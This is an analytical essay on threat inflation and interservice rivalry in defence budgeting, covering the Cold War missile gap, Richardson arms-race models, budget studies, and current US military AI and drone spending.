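A rival agency's response to a threat estimate depends on whether the total budget can grow. If the sponsor will pay for more, the rival can describe a different threat that its own weapons would counter, and both programmes grow. If the budget is fixed, the rival does better to argue that the first threat is exaggerated. Threat inflation should therefore raise total spending mainly when the budget can grow, because a fixed budget gives someone in government a reason to correct the estimate.

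Rewards other than money can distort an estimate in the same way. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described a Soviet example to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so they sent worthless reports.

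But an honest planner will also prepare for more enemy missiles than he expects. Suppose that the enemy could have any number from 0 to 200, all equally likely, and that each missile the planner fails to prepare for does nine times as much harm as each one he prepares for needlessly. He should prepare for one more missile as long as the chance that the enemy has it is above one in ten, which means preparing for 180, although on average he expects 100. An agency that bore none of the cost of unnecessary weapons would say 200, and a sponsor would have trouble telling it from the honest planner.

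The sponsor could learn more by asking for the reasoning. An honest planner can give both his best estimate and his higher planning figure, and explain the difference, while a self-serving agency will present its 200 as the most likely figure. As evidence improves, an honest planner's safety margin should shrink, or at least not grow in proportion to his best estimate. He should be just as cautious about threats that another agency's weapons would counter. If his figures are reasonable, people with nothing to gain from them should reach similar ones.

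### The missile gap

The dispute over missiles grew out of an earlier one over bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bison long-range bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. The next year, US intelligence agencies predicted in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach America. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers of Bisons in photographs and concluded that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

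The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. He points out that a large Soviet bomber force was likely to bring the Air Force a larger share of the defence budget, and that Army intelligence unsurprisingly sided with the CIA.

The quarrel ended when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The agencies dropped their forecast of a large Soviet bomber force and predicted instead that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan found no solid evidence for this number, and says that Air Force intelligence had essentially crossed out "bombers" and written "ICBMs". CIA analysts accepted the number too, so the Air Force and the CIA both began by believing in a missile gap that did not exist.

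The agencies disagreed about it in February 1960. The table shows how many ICBM launchers each agency expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1963. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, gives most of these forecasts. The August 1960 and September 1961 forecasts are in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

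| Date of forecast | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | low end of majority range | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | same as majority | 75–125 | 250 |

The true number was 91. Even the agencies' forecasts for the following year were far too high. In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 launchers by mid-1961, the CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy expected 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), but the actual number was four.

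The low Army and Navy figures are what one would expect from services competing for a limited budget, since a small Soviet force weakened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and thought the footnotes served each service's short-term interests. Both worked for the CIA, and the story reflects well on the agency, but the figures also fit the services' interests.

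The services also disagreed about what to conclude from a lack of evidence. Analysts had looked hard for launch sites and found almost none. The Army's intelligence chief argued that this was evidence that few existed, and that his colleagues' estimates were too high because they ignored it. The Air Force thought the analysts were missing the sites.

The Air Force had its own list of suspected sites but at first did not share the data behind it. Colonel Earl McFarland, who chaired the agencies' joint missile committee, had to demand the data from his own service. A working group then assessed about 95 possible locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

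Officials who lowered the estimate faced tough questioning in Congress. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, explained the new forecast to two Senate committees. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, asked why the agencies had changed the "yardstick" for measuring the threat. The committees' special counsel, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined Dulles vigorously, and Dulles came away angry. By contrast, Air Force generals who claimed that the Soviet Union could destroy America's nuclear forces often had the support of influential senators, including Johnson and John F. Kennedy.

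Contractors also took part. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviet Union had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. McFarland's committee found nothing to support this and suspected that Lanphier's sources had included shorter-range missiles. But Lanphier also reasoned that six tests were too few for a country about to deploy 100 or more missiles, so either the count or the forecast had to be wrong. Over the following months Dulles and his staff decided that the forecast was wrong.

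### What the photographs showed

American U-2 spy planes had photographed the main Soviet test ranges, but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have put missiles. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included two suspected launch complexes, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. That August a satellite from the secret Corona programme sent back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

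In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. By summer, satellite photographs had ruled out many of the suspected sites. The agencies concluded that the first Soviet ICBM had been too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller one.

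On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. The new forecast for 1963 was much more accurate than the earlier ones. A later US estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963.

It is harder to say how much the inflated estimates added to spending. Bird and Bird note that after the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Those Soviet successes were real, so spending would probably have risen without any exaggeration. Spending also did not fall to match the corrected estimates, and McNamara went on to build 1,000 Minutemen. An alarming estimate may therefore help start a programme that correcting the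 estimate does not stop.

### Caution or self-interest?

The Air Force's figures look more self-serving than cautious. In August 1960 its intelligence chief presented the forecast of 700 launchers as the most likely Soviet programme, not as a worst case. The gap between its forecasts and those of most other agencies also grew as the evidence improved. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was 1.6 times the midpoint of the majority's range in February 1960 and 2.5 times in September 1961, when the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. The Air Force also expected more Soviet bombers than the other agencies did. But the Navy recorded no objection to the submarine figures in the August 1960 summary, although higher figures might have helped its budget.

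Most of the Air Force's error for mid-1961, however, had a source other than its interest in buying missiles. Its forecast was 196 launchers too high, but the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was 146 too high, about three-quarters of the Air Force's error. The State Department, which had no missiles to buy either, expected a force between the CIA's figure and the Air Force's. The comparison isn't perfect, because the CIA had long depended on the Air Force for data and might have picked up some of its bias.

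Kaplan blames the belief, shared by nearly everyone including the CIA's sceptics, that Soviet leaders wanted a large force aimed at the United States and would build it as fast as they could. Air Force intelligence also believed they wanted decisive superiority. Someone sure of that could look at a photograph that showed no weapons and sincerely conclude that they were well camouflaged. Bendor and Hammond's warning applies here, because a sincere disagreement about beliefs can look just like a fight over money. Institutional bias is still possible, though, because a service may tend to promote officers whose sincere beliefs suit its interests.

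Rivalry also helped to correct the mistake. If the Air Force had kept its control over estimates of Soviet long-range weapons, the president might have seen only a forecast of 700 launchers. In August 1960 the agencies put three programmes, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers, on one chart and stated which one each agency believed. According to Kaplan, the CIA's analysts were eager to work on strategic weapons, and proving the Air Force wrong was the best way into that field.

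### China in the case for AI spending

China now has the role in arguments about AI budgets that the Soviet Union had in budget arguments in 1960. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America's technological predominance was "under threat", as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) recounts. It called for federal spending on AI research to double every year and reach $32 billion by 2026, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026). That schedule implies spending of about $2 billion in 2022. It is hard to see how anyone could derive a sixteenfold rise in four years from an estimate of China's capabilities, and the target seems more like an expression of urgency.

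In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon in a memorandum that the shift to AI "is a race". He also tied exercise funding to AI use. If a military exercise makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems, the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation will review its funding. This gives every commander a reason to put AI into an exercise whether or not it helps, which supports the shaping claim.

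Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". This is the cautious planner's reasoning again, and it depends on how accurately Hegseth estimated the two risks.

Companies describe the same race when they ask for favourable policies. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google told it that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the ban did not become law. Supporters said that America would lose to China without it.

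Abiri argues that the belief is true only if a fast country can keep its lead, rules slow developers down, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He rejects all three conditions because AI capabilities spread within months, well-designed rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty, and a country that removes safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to use AI for disinformation or biological weapons. He thinks the belief persists because companies like to avoid oversight and politicians like simple stories.

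Others make similar charges. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology companies and other "technology actors" as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the harsher view that the race between the two countries began as a fiction, that many of its promoters stand to gain from it, and that the real race to build human-level AI is among mostly American companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites *When the Chips Are Down*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree at least that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

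A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and some of them seem to believe it. *The three main doctrines* quotes an account of private conversations with senior Biden administration officials that kept returning to China, whatever the officials had said in public.

But AI companies have less reason than the armed services had to correct one another. The Army and Navy gained from a low estimate because they were competing with the Air Force for the same money. OpenAI, Google and Meta can all benefit from lighter regulation, so none of them gains much by arguing that the others exaggerate the Chinese threat.

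Where companies' interests differ, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same threat. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin said she could not understand why the government was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China if winning mattered so much. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that the industry was divided over whether such sales would keep China dependent on American technology, The Cipher Brief reported. The White House had decided that the sales would keep China dependent, provided the chips were two versions old. That may be right, but it is also the most convenient conclusion for chip sellers.

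### How large is the American lead?

China's progress in AI is real, regardless of who benefits from pointing it out. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China America's principal competitor in AI and attributes its rise to state support, strong companies, a large scientific workforce, plentiful data and a huge domestic market. American limits on chip exports have made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and Chinese developers have responded with models that need less computing power.

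Outsiders can also measure some of this progress, which they could hardly do with Soviet missiles in 1960. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. Abiri reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He uses the figure to show that a lead doesn't last, but it also shows that the competitor is real.

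That figure dates from early 2025. At the May 2026 hearing, Michael put the American lead at six to 12 months. He said the latest evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had found that the lead had grown by a few months. The two measures don't necessarily conflict, because Stanford compared scores at one moment, while Michael, more than a year later, estimated how long China would need to catch up. The institute buys no weapons, so its estimates are more credible than the Pentagon's, much as the CIA's were more credible than the Air Force's. Michael's summary of its work is less independent, because he was defending the Pentagon's technology plans at the time.

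The Air Force argued in 1960 that America was falling behind. Michael argues that America is ahead and should try to extend its lead, and President Trump has also said that it leads China. Officials can ask for money to close a gap or to protect a lead. It is useful to ask them what measurement would persuade them to request less, because if none would, the size of the gap does not determine the request.

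Public tests also show little about how well the Chinese armed forces use AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can count its opponent's aircraft and tanks, but may have to fight a war to learn whose software for controlling drone swarms is better. Threats are therefore easier to inflate for military AI, the kind the Pentagon wants to buy, than for commercial models.

### Scharre's test for an arms race

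An arms race is usually defined as two countries increasing their weapons or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre doubts that military AI fits this definition. In October 2025 he estimated that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and he described an "adoption competition" in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use the technology best.

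The 2027 request appears to weaken the spending half of his argument. It included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, about 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the administration wanted for defence, on top of other AI spending. But much of the $54.6 billion would buy drones rather than AI, and all but $1 billion depended on a reconciliation bill that senators doubted would pass. If Congress provided only the $1 billion, the group would receive less than 0.1 per cent of the base budget.

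The request is weaker evidence that America is responding to China. When Michael told senators that the rules on autonomous weapons needed an update, he cited what adversaries could do but also lessons from the fighting in Iran, and other officials had pointed to Ukraine. An army that buys drones because of lessons from other wars may be right to do so, but it is not matching Chinese purchases. To find an arms race, a researcher would need to compare both countries' military AI spending over several years, and there is no reliable public data series for China.

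Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms race dynamics are "already observable". They are referring to countries testing AI weapons in current wars and sharing what they learn, which can happen without a large rise in anyone's budget. Scharre could accept this and still deny that there is an arms race in spending.

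## Separating domestic from foreign causes of military growth

Researchers can use several decades of military budgets from two hostile countries to measure how closely each country's spending follows its rival's, as the action-reaction model predicts, and how closely it follows that country's own past spending, which would point to domestic causes. Political scientists and economists did a lot of this work during the Cold War, mostly on American and Soviet spending.

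### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His equation for one country's arms is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's level of arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms. The coefficient a, which Richardson called "fatigue", measures how strongly the burden of existing arms discourages the country from adding more. The constant g stands for "grievance", a push to arm that doesn't depend on how many weapons either side has. The rival has a matching equation, dy/dt = lx − by + h.

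Suppose that a country's arms (x) are 100, its rival's arms (y) are 80, the reaction coefficient (k) is 0.2, the fatigue coefficient (a) is 0.15 and grievance (g) is 2. Reaction to the rival's arms adds 16 a year, fatigue subtracts 15 and grievance adds 2, so the country's arms grow by 3 a year. If the rival has the same coefficients, both countries will keep arming without limit, because reaction outweighs fatigue. If the fatigue coefficient were 0.25 on both sides, each country would settle at 40. In general, the two countries reach a stable level when ab is greater than kl, where b and l are the rival's fatigue and reaction coefficients.

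Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson never specified what x measures, which could be warships, warheads, spending or even hostility. The coefficient a could likewise represent fatigue, the speed at which a government moves towards the forces it wants, or bureaucratic inertia, without changing the equation. So a model that most people treat as explaining military growth by foreign causes may also include substantial domestic causes. Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which could apply to a frightened public or to a bureaucracy following its routines.

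Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But Smith notes that spending can also grow exponentially if each country has a strong arms industry and ignores the other, or if both are responding to a third country.

### Budgets that follow last year's

The best-known domestic model came from research on ordinary government agencies. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, compared what agencies requested with what Congress provided between 1947 and 1963. They found that a few simple, stable rules reproduced most of the results. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed multiple of last year's budget, and Congress grants a fixed share of the request. For example, if an agency always asks for 12 per cent more than last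 year's budget and Congress always cuts the request by 6.25 per cent, the budget grows by 5 per cent a year, whatever is happening in the world.

Political scientists call this *incremental budgeting*. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) list three reasons why officials might budget this way: small changes are easier to reverse if they turn out to be mistakes, everyone knows roughly what to expect, and the many institutions involved have to compromise. Officials could budget this way for any of these reasons without wanting a bigger agency.

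Davis and colleagues studied more than half of the non-defence agencies but left out the armed services. That left others to test whether the model also works for defence, where a war can disrupt any routine.

### Why the same figures fit both models

Suppose a country spends 100, then 105, then 110.25, while its rival spends 80, 84 and 88.2. The country's budget is always exactly 1.05 times its own previous budget and exactly 1.3125 times the rival's previous budget. A mixture that gives half the weight to each rule fits just as well, so we can't determine from these figures how much either cause matters.

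The models' predictions differ only if the rival does something unexpected. In the table, the rival cuts its spending to 80 in the fourth year.

| Year | Country's budget | Rival's budget | 1.05 × country's last budget | 1.3125 × rival's last budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | – | – |
| 2 | 105 | 84 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 110.25 | 88.2 | 110.25 | 110.25 |
| 4 | 115.76 | 80 | 115.76 | 115.76 |
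| 5 | not yet known | not yet known | 121.55 | 105 |

If the country spends about 121 in the fifth year, it is probably following its own past spending, and if it spends about 105, it is probably following its rival's. But years like this are rare, and other things often change at the same time. The end of a war, for example, would give both countries a reason to cut spending.

The two models are also mathematically similar. In Richardson's equation for yearly budgets, this year's budget equals (1 − a) times last year's, plus k times the rival's, plus g. If k and g are zero and a is −0.05, this is the incremental model. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether k is greater than zero after controlling for last year's budget.

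### Tests on Cold War budgets

Rattinger's *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy* (1975) studied the European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact from 1950. It estimated how fast each country's defence spending would grow through bureaucratic momentum alone, then tested whether departures from that path followed the other alliance's spending or the level of tension in Europe. Both factors had little influence compared with momentum, though their effects differed between the two alliances.

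This design favours momentum as an explanation. If it were applied to the first three years in the table, momentum would explain everything and leave no departures for the rival to explain, even if the country had been copying its rival all along. Rattinger's result shows that European budgets moved along steady paths, but it is weaker evidence about what set them on those paths. Rattinger seems to have thought the trends needed more explanation, and he examined the role of time in a follow-up essay, *Rüstung in Europa*.

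Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, compared the two explanations on more equal terms. He forecast American defence spending from 1954 to 1973 using a Richardson model, a model based on Davis and colleagues' work, and a naive forecast that carried recent spending forward. He could not distinguish the three by accuracy. This result is disappointing for both theories but refutes neither, since two different causes can produce equally good forecasts.

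Cusack and Ward (1981), in *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic of China*, compared an arms race model with the idea that governments use military budgets to manage politics and the economy at home. Their data ran from 1949 to 1978. The arms race model did badly for all three countries, but they found considerable support for the domestic explanation in the United States and the Soviet Union. The results varied with which spending estimates they used, especially for the Soviet Union.

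Cusack and Ward examined changes in spending from year to year. If a budget runs 300, 310, 305, 330, a prediction that each budget will equal the last one is never wrong by more than 8 per cent, but it misses every change. Over a long series, a statistical test on the totals would attribute most of the variation in spending to the previous year's budget. Marra (1984), in *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process*, asked whether such a result is a real explanation or only a statistical one. This objection applies less to Cusack and Ward's findings than to studies of total spending.

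### Better data and methods

Two rivals' military budgets can each influence the other, and ordinary regression handles this badly. In *Defense budget interactions revisited*, Shishko (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets with new CIA figures for Soviet spending. He used both ordinary regression and a method that estimates the equations together to account for this mutual influence. He thought neither produced estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy.

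Marra reviewed the American studies and found a growing consensus that the United States did not react to Soviet military spending, which he thought odd because defence secretaries regularly said that it did. He therefore divided the budget process into four steps: the services' request, the president's recommendation, Congress's appropriation and the Pentagon's actual spending. Using data for fiscal years 1947 to 1980, he found that decision-makers responded to Soviet behaviour as well as to domestic politics and the economy. His data included the Korean War, which most earlier studies had left out. That omission was unfortunate because a sudden war is one of the few occasions when explanations based on inertia and on reaction predict very different budgets.

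Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, extended this approach with a new estimate of Soviet spending and a measure of American public opinion. They concluded that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction directly caused a very substantial part of the increase in American military spending after 1978.

This is the best evidence here for a foreign cause, but American officials could respond only to what they believed the Soviet Union was spending. As the missile gap showed, agencies with something to gain may help produce such beliefs. If an inflated estimate leads to a larger budget, a researcher will measure a reaction to the Soviet Union even though part of the cause was in Washington. A researcher who uses corrected figures may instead miss a real reaction to a threat that officials sincerely overestimated.

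Later research has not settled the matter. Smith says that most surveys, including one he wrote with Paul Dunne in 2007, find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like the best case for an action-reaction model. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 gave it more support, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The estimates also vary with the measure of spending, the form of the equation and the other factors included, so a researcher could keep adjusting a model until it confirmed what they already believed.

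Together, these studies make it hard to defend the idea of a simple arms race in which each country copies the other's budget, but they don't justify concluding that foreign threats hardly matter. Ostrom and Marra's result suggests that some earlier studies failed to find a reaction because they used poor data or treated a budget as a single decision.

### Inertia and rivalry

Even if last year's budget were the main cause of this year's, that would be evidence of organisational inertia but not yet of competition between agencies. Even a country with only one armed service would have reasons to keep its budget stable, because soldiers expect to be paid every year, a submarine takes several years to build, and a legislature with little time will start from last year's bill.

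Domestic causes also include much more than rivalry. A president who raises defence spending to reduce unemployment before an election has a domestic motive unrelated to rivalry between the Army and the Air Force. Marra found little support for this election theory, but a study that groups all domestic causes together still does not isolate the effect of rivalry.

National totals can't show rivalry between services. Suppose the Army and the Air Force each have a budget of 50, and the total rises to 105. The total would be the same whether Congress gave both services 5 per cent more or the Air Force won a new mission and took the whole increase. Marra's four steps don't solve this problem, because he treated the services as one group. In 1984 he observed that nobody had yet successfully turned Allison's bargaining model into a formal model and tested it.

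A test of rivalry would need data on each service's budget requests. If the services are competing, the Army should ask for more than its own trend would predict after the Air Force wins a mission, even though the foreign threat has not changed. To support the claim that rivalry raises total military spending, the total would also have to rise above the level that the threat and the economy would predict. Stable budget shares would be hard to interpret, since they could result from either a truce between the services or intense but evenly matched competition.

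Histories of individual weapons can help separate domestic from foreign causes where spending totals can't. The German scholar Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought these histories made the action-reaction model "highly dubious". The Jupiter missile is a good example because the Army's stated reasons for building it survive. But we can't work out from a few famous weapons how much rivalry added to total spending, and historians may well choose the cases with the most dramatic quarrels.

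### Counting spending on AI

For military AI, a researcher would want six figures for every service and agency in every year:

- what it first asked the Pentagon for
- how much the Pentagon cut
- what the president requested
- what Congress provided
- what the agency spent
- what the resulting systems could do in tests or in the field

The Pentagon doesn't normally publish the first two. McNamara's 1961 memorandum, which set out each service chief's recommendations, is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one budget cycle. The researcher would also need comparable Chinese figures and the dates when each agency learned of a rival's plans.

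Deciding what counts as AI is harder. The Pentagon defines it as technology that performs tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence. That could include software that picks targets, predicts engine failures or checks accounts. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, groups the Pentagon's requests under three headings. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

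| Fiscal year | AI | AI-related | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 927 | – | 3,700 |
| 2021 | 871 | 789 (cloud computing) | 1,700 |
| 2022 | 874 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,100 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,800 | 1,400 (linking command systems) | – |
| 2025 | 1,800 | 1,400 (linking command systems) | – |
| 2026 | – | 200 (automated auditing) | 13,400 |

The 2025 figure is for AI and the 2026 figure is for autonomy, so the change of category could account for most of the more than sevenfold increase between them. The $13.4 billion for autonomy covers remotely operated drones and weapons, including much more than the AI inside them, but leaves out AI for maintenance, supply chains and office work. Agencies with intelligence missions may keep some or all of their AI spending secret, so even a consistent series would be incomplete.

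The AI column is the most complete, but it has only six figures and therefore five year-to-year changes. Richardson's equation has three coefficients to estimate, which leaves almost no data to test the model, even before accounting for the war in Ukraine or the release of ChatGPT.

Reorganisations can also create false growth. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over AI oversight in 2022. Its appropriations then rose from $10.3 million in fiscal 2022 to $320.4 million in 2023, according to Forecast International's *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense*. The office's appropriations grew 31-fold, but the Pentagon's total AI request grew by only about a quarter. An analyst who looked only at the office might mistake what was mostly a transfer of work for real growth.

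Contract values are also an unreliable measure of the build-up, because a contract's ceiling can far exceed what the military spends, and the spending may not produce working equipment. In July 2025 the Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with Palantir, a data-analysis company, but Toh and Ayoub list only $71 million as committed. An Army contract for augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of $22 billion, but Microsoft, which won it in 2018, did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army later moved the contract to the weapons company Anduril.

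Even comparisons of AI spending between defence and the rest of government are uncertain. In *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump*, a talk on the history of the Pentagon's AI projects, Chaudhry estimated that the government spends 20 or 50 times as much on military AI as on other AI, depending on the method. Defence receives over 95 per cent of government AI spending by either method, but if military spending is the same in both calculations, the estimates of civilian spending differ by a factor of two and a half.

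Researchers could avoid most of the changes in definition by following a fixed list of programmes from year to year, whatever the Pentagon calls them. Chaudhry points out that many projects have continued from one administration to the next, sometimes under slightly different names. But a fixed list would miss programmes that agencies started later. Researchers would most want to see those, since an agency that feels threatened by a rival may well respond by starting its own programme.

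## Rivalry over military and intelligence AI in the United States

In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published a plan called the Strategic Computing Initiative to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It was one of the first large military AI programmes. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how DARPA won support for it.

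When DARPA's leaders asked Congress for money, they cited a Japanese project as the reason for urgency. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had begun a ten-year effort to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason as well as calculate. Japan was an ally rather than a military rival, but Congress was already worried about Japanese competition in electronics.

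Support inside the Pentagon depended on the armed services. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for general research on chips, computer design and software, and expected uses to follow. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the services would pay only for machines they could picture. The plan offered each service one application: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around its aircraft carriers.

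DARPA seems to have chosen these three applications to win the support of the military services one at a time, which supports the claim that bargaining shaped the program. But there was also a technical case for them, because the vehicle needed vision, the pilot's assistant needed speech and the Navy's system needed planning software. A fourth application that engineers preferred, but that DARPA dropped because no service wanted it, would be better evidence of bargaining.

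Roland and Shiman put the extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years. That was roughly a thirtieth of 1 per cent of the defence budget, far too little to affect the total. The Army's vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions, but DARPA dropped it before the Army had anything to use. The pilot's assistant never entered service. The Navy did best, since its Pacific Fleet used an early system to track which ships were ready for action. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced some real advances in computing but never achieved machine intelligence.

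DARPA began to cut its AI research in the late 1980s, while the Japanese project was still running. If fear of Japan had been the main reason for the programme, DARPA would probably have kept up its funding for longer. But by then it was becoming clear that the Japanese were struggling too.

### The Navy and the X-47B

The services have sometimes turned down autonomous weapons that worked. The Navy's experimental drone, the X-47B, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in the air two years later. The Navy could have developed it into a pilotless attack aircraft, but chose to develop a drone tanker, the MQ-25, to refuel its piloted fighters.

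Imbrie and Horowitz saw bureaucratic politics in the Navy's choice of a tanker drone over a strike drone. The choice fits their view, because a tanker helps pilots do their jobs, while a strike drone might replace them. But the Navy was using some of its own fighters as tankers, and a drone that took over this work would free them for combat. The X-47B was also a demonstrator, and a combat version would have needed much more work. Bureaucratic politics and these practical considerations probably both played a part.

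The Navy was still working to field the MQ-25 in autumn 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. The Air Force and Navy are also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that will fly alongside piloted ones. The two services seem more willing to accept autonomy when it leaves the pilot in charge. If so, a defence secretary who wants other kinds of drones has a reason to give the money to another organisation.

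### Offices outside the services

The Pentagon's civilian leaders have set up a series of central AI offices. In 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center followed in 2018, and the Pentagon folded it into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Maven is the best evidence of capability among them, since American commanders were using it by 2024 to help find targets in the Middle East.

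Replicator was the first of these efforts intended to supply weapons in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023 that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. At the end of that period, the press reported that hundreds had been delivered.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over Replicator's work. Breaking Defense notes that Replicator's drones were intended particularly for the Pacific, where the likely enemy is China. Officials now defend the group's budget mostly with examples from Ukraine and the Middle East. The effort has survived changes of president, name and main argument. Strong domestic support for the programme could explain this, but so could a good idea that applies in several wars.

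### What the Pentagon requested

Published figures for the 2027 drone request range from $53.6 billion to about $75 billion. The Pentagon's budget documents show that these figures differ mostly in what they cover.

| Amount ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 53.6 | The autonomous warfare group's money from reconciliation |
| 54.6 | The same, plus $1.0 billion for the group in the base budget |
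| 74.2 | The $53.6 billion, plus $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| about 75 | Probably the $74.2 billion plus the group's $1.0 billion |

The $53.6 billion figure comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which lists all of it in a single research and development line under the group's name. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists the same amount for the group in mandatory funding, which comes from outside the yearly appropriations, plus $1.0 billion in discretionary funding. The $20.6 billion figure for other systems comes from the Department of War's slide deck *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

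The Pentagon's planned spending on drones grew far less, proportionally, than the group's own budget. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). If those categories match the new ones, the department's total request for both grew about four and a half times.

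Even that may be too high, because the Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year" investment. Spread evenly over four years, it would come to $13.4 billion a year.

The group's reconciliation money has five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, and to show manufacturers that there will be steady demand
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites
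- $13.5 billion for supplying autonomous forces under attack, including leased sites and thousands of containers
- $4.5 billion for *collaborative autonomy*, the software and controls that let machines from different makers work together
- $4.3 billion for training operators and commanders, and for exercises and upkeep

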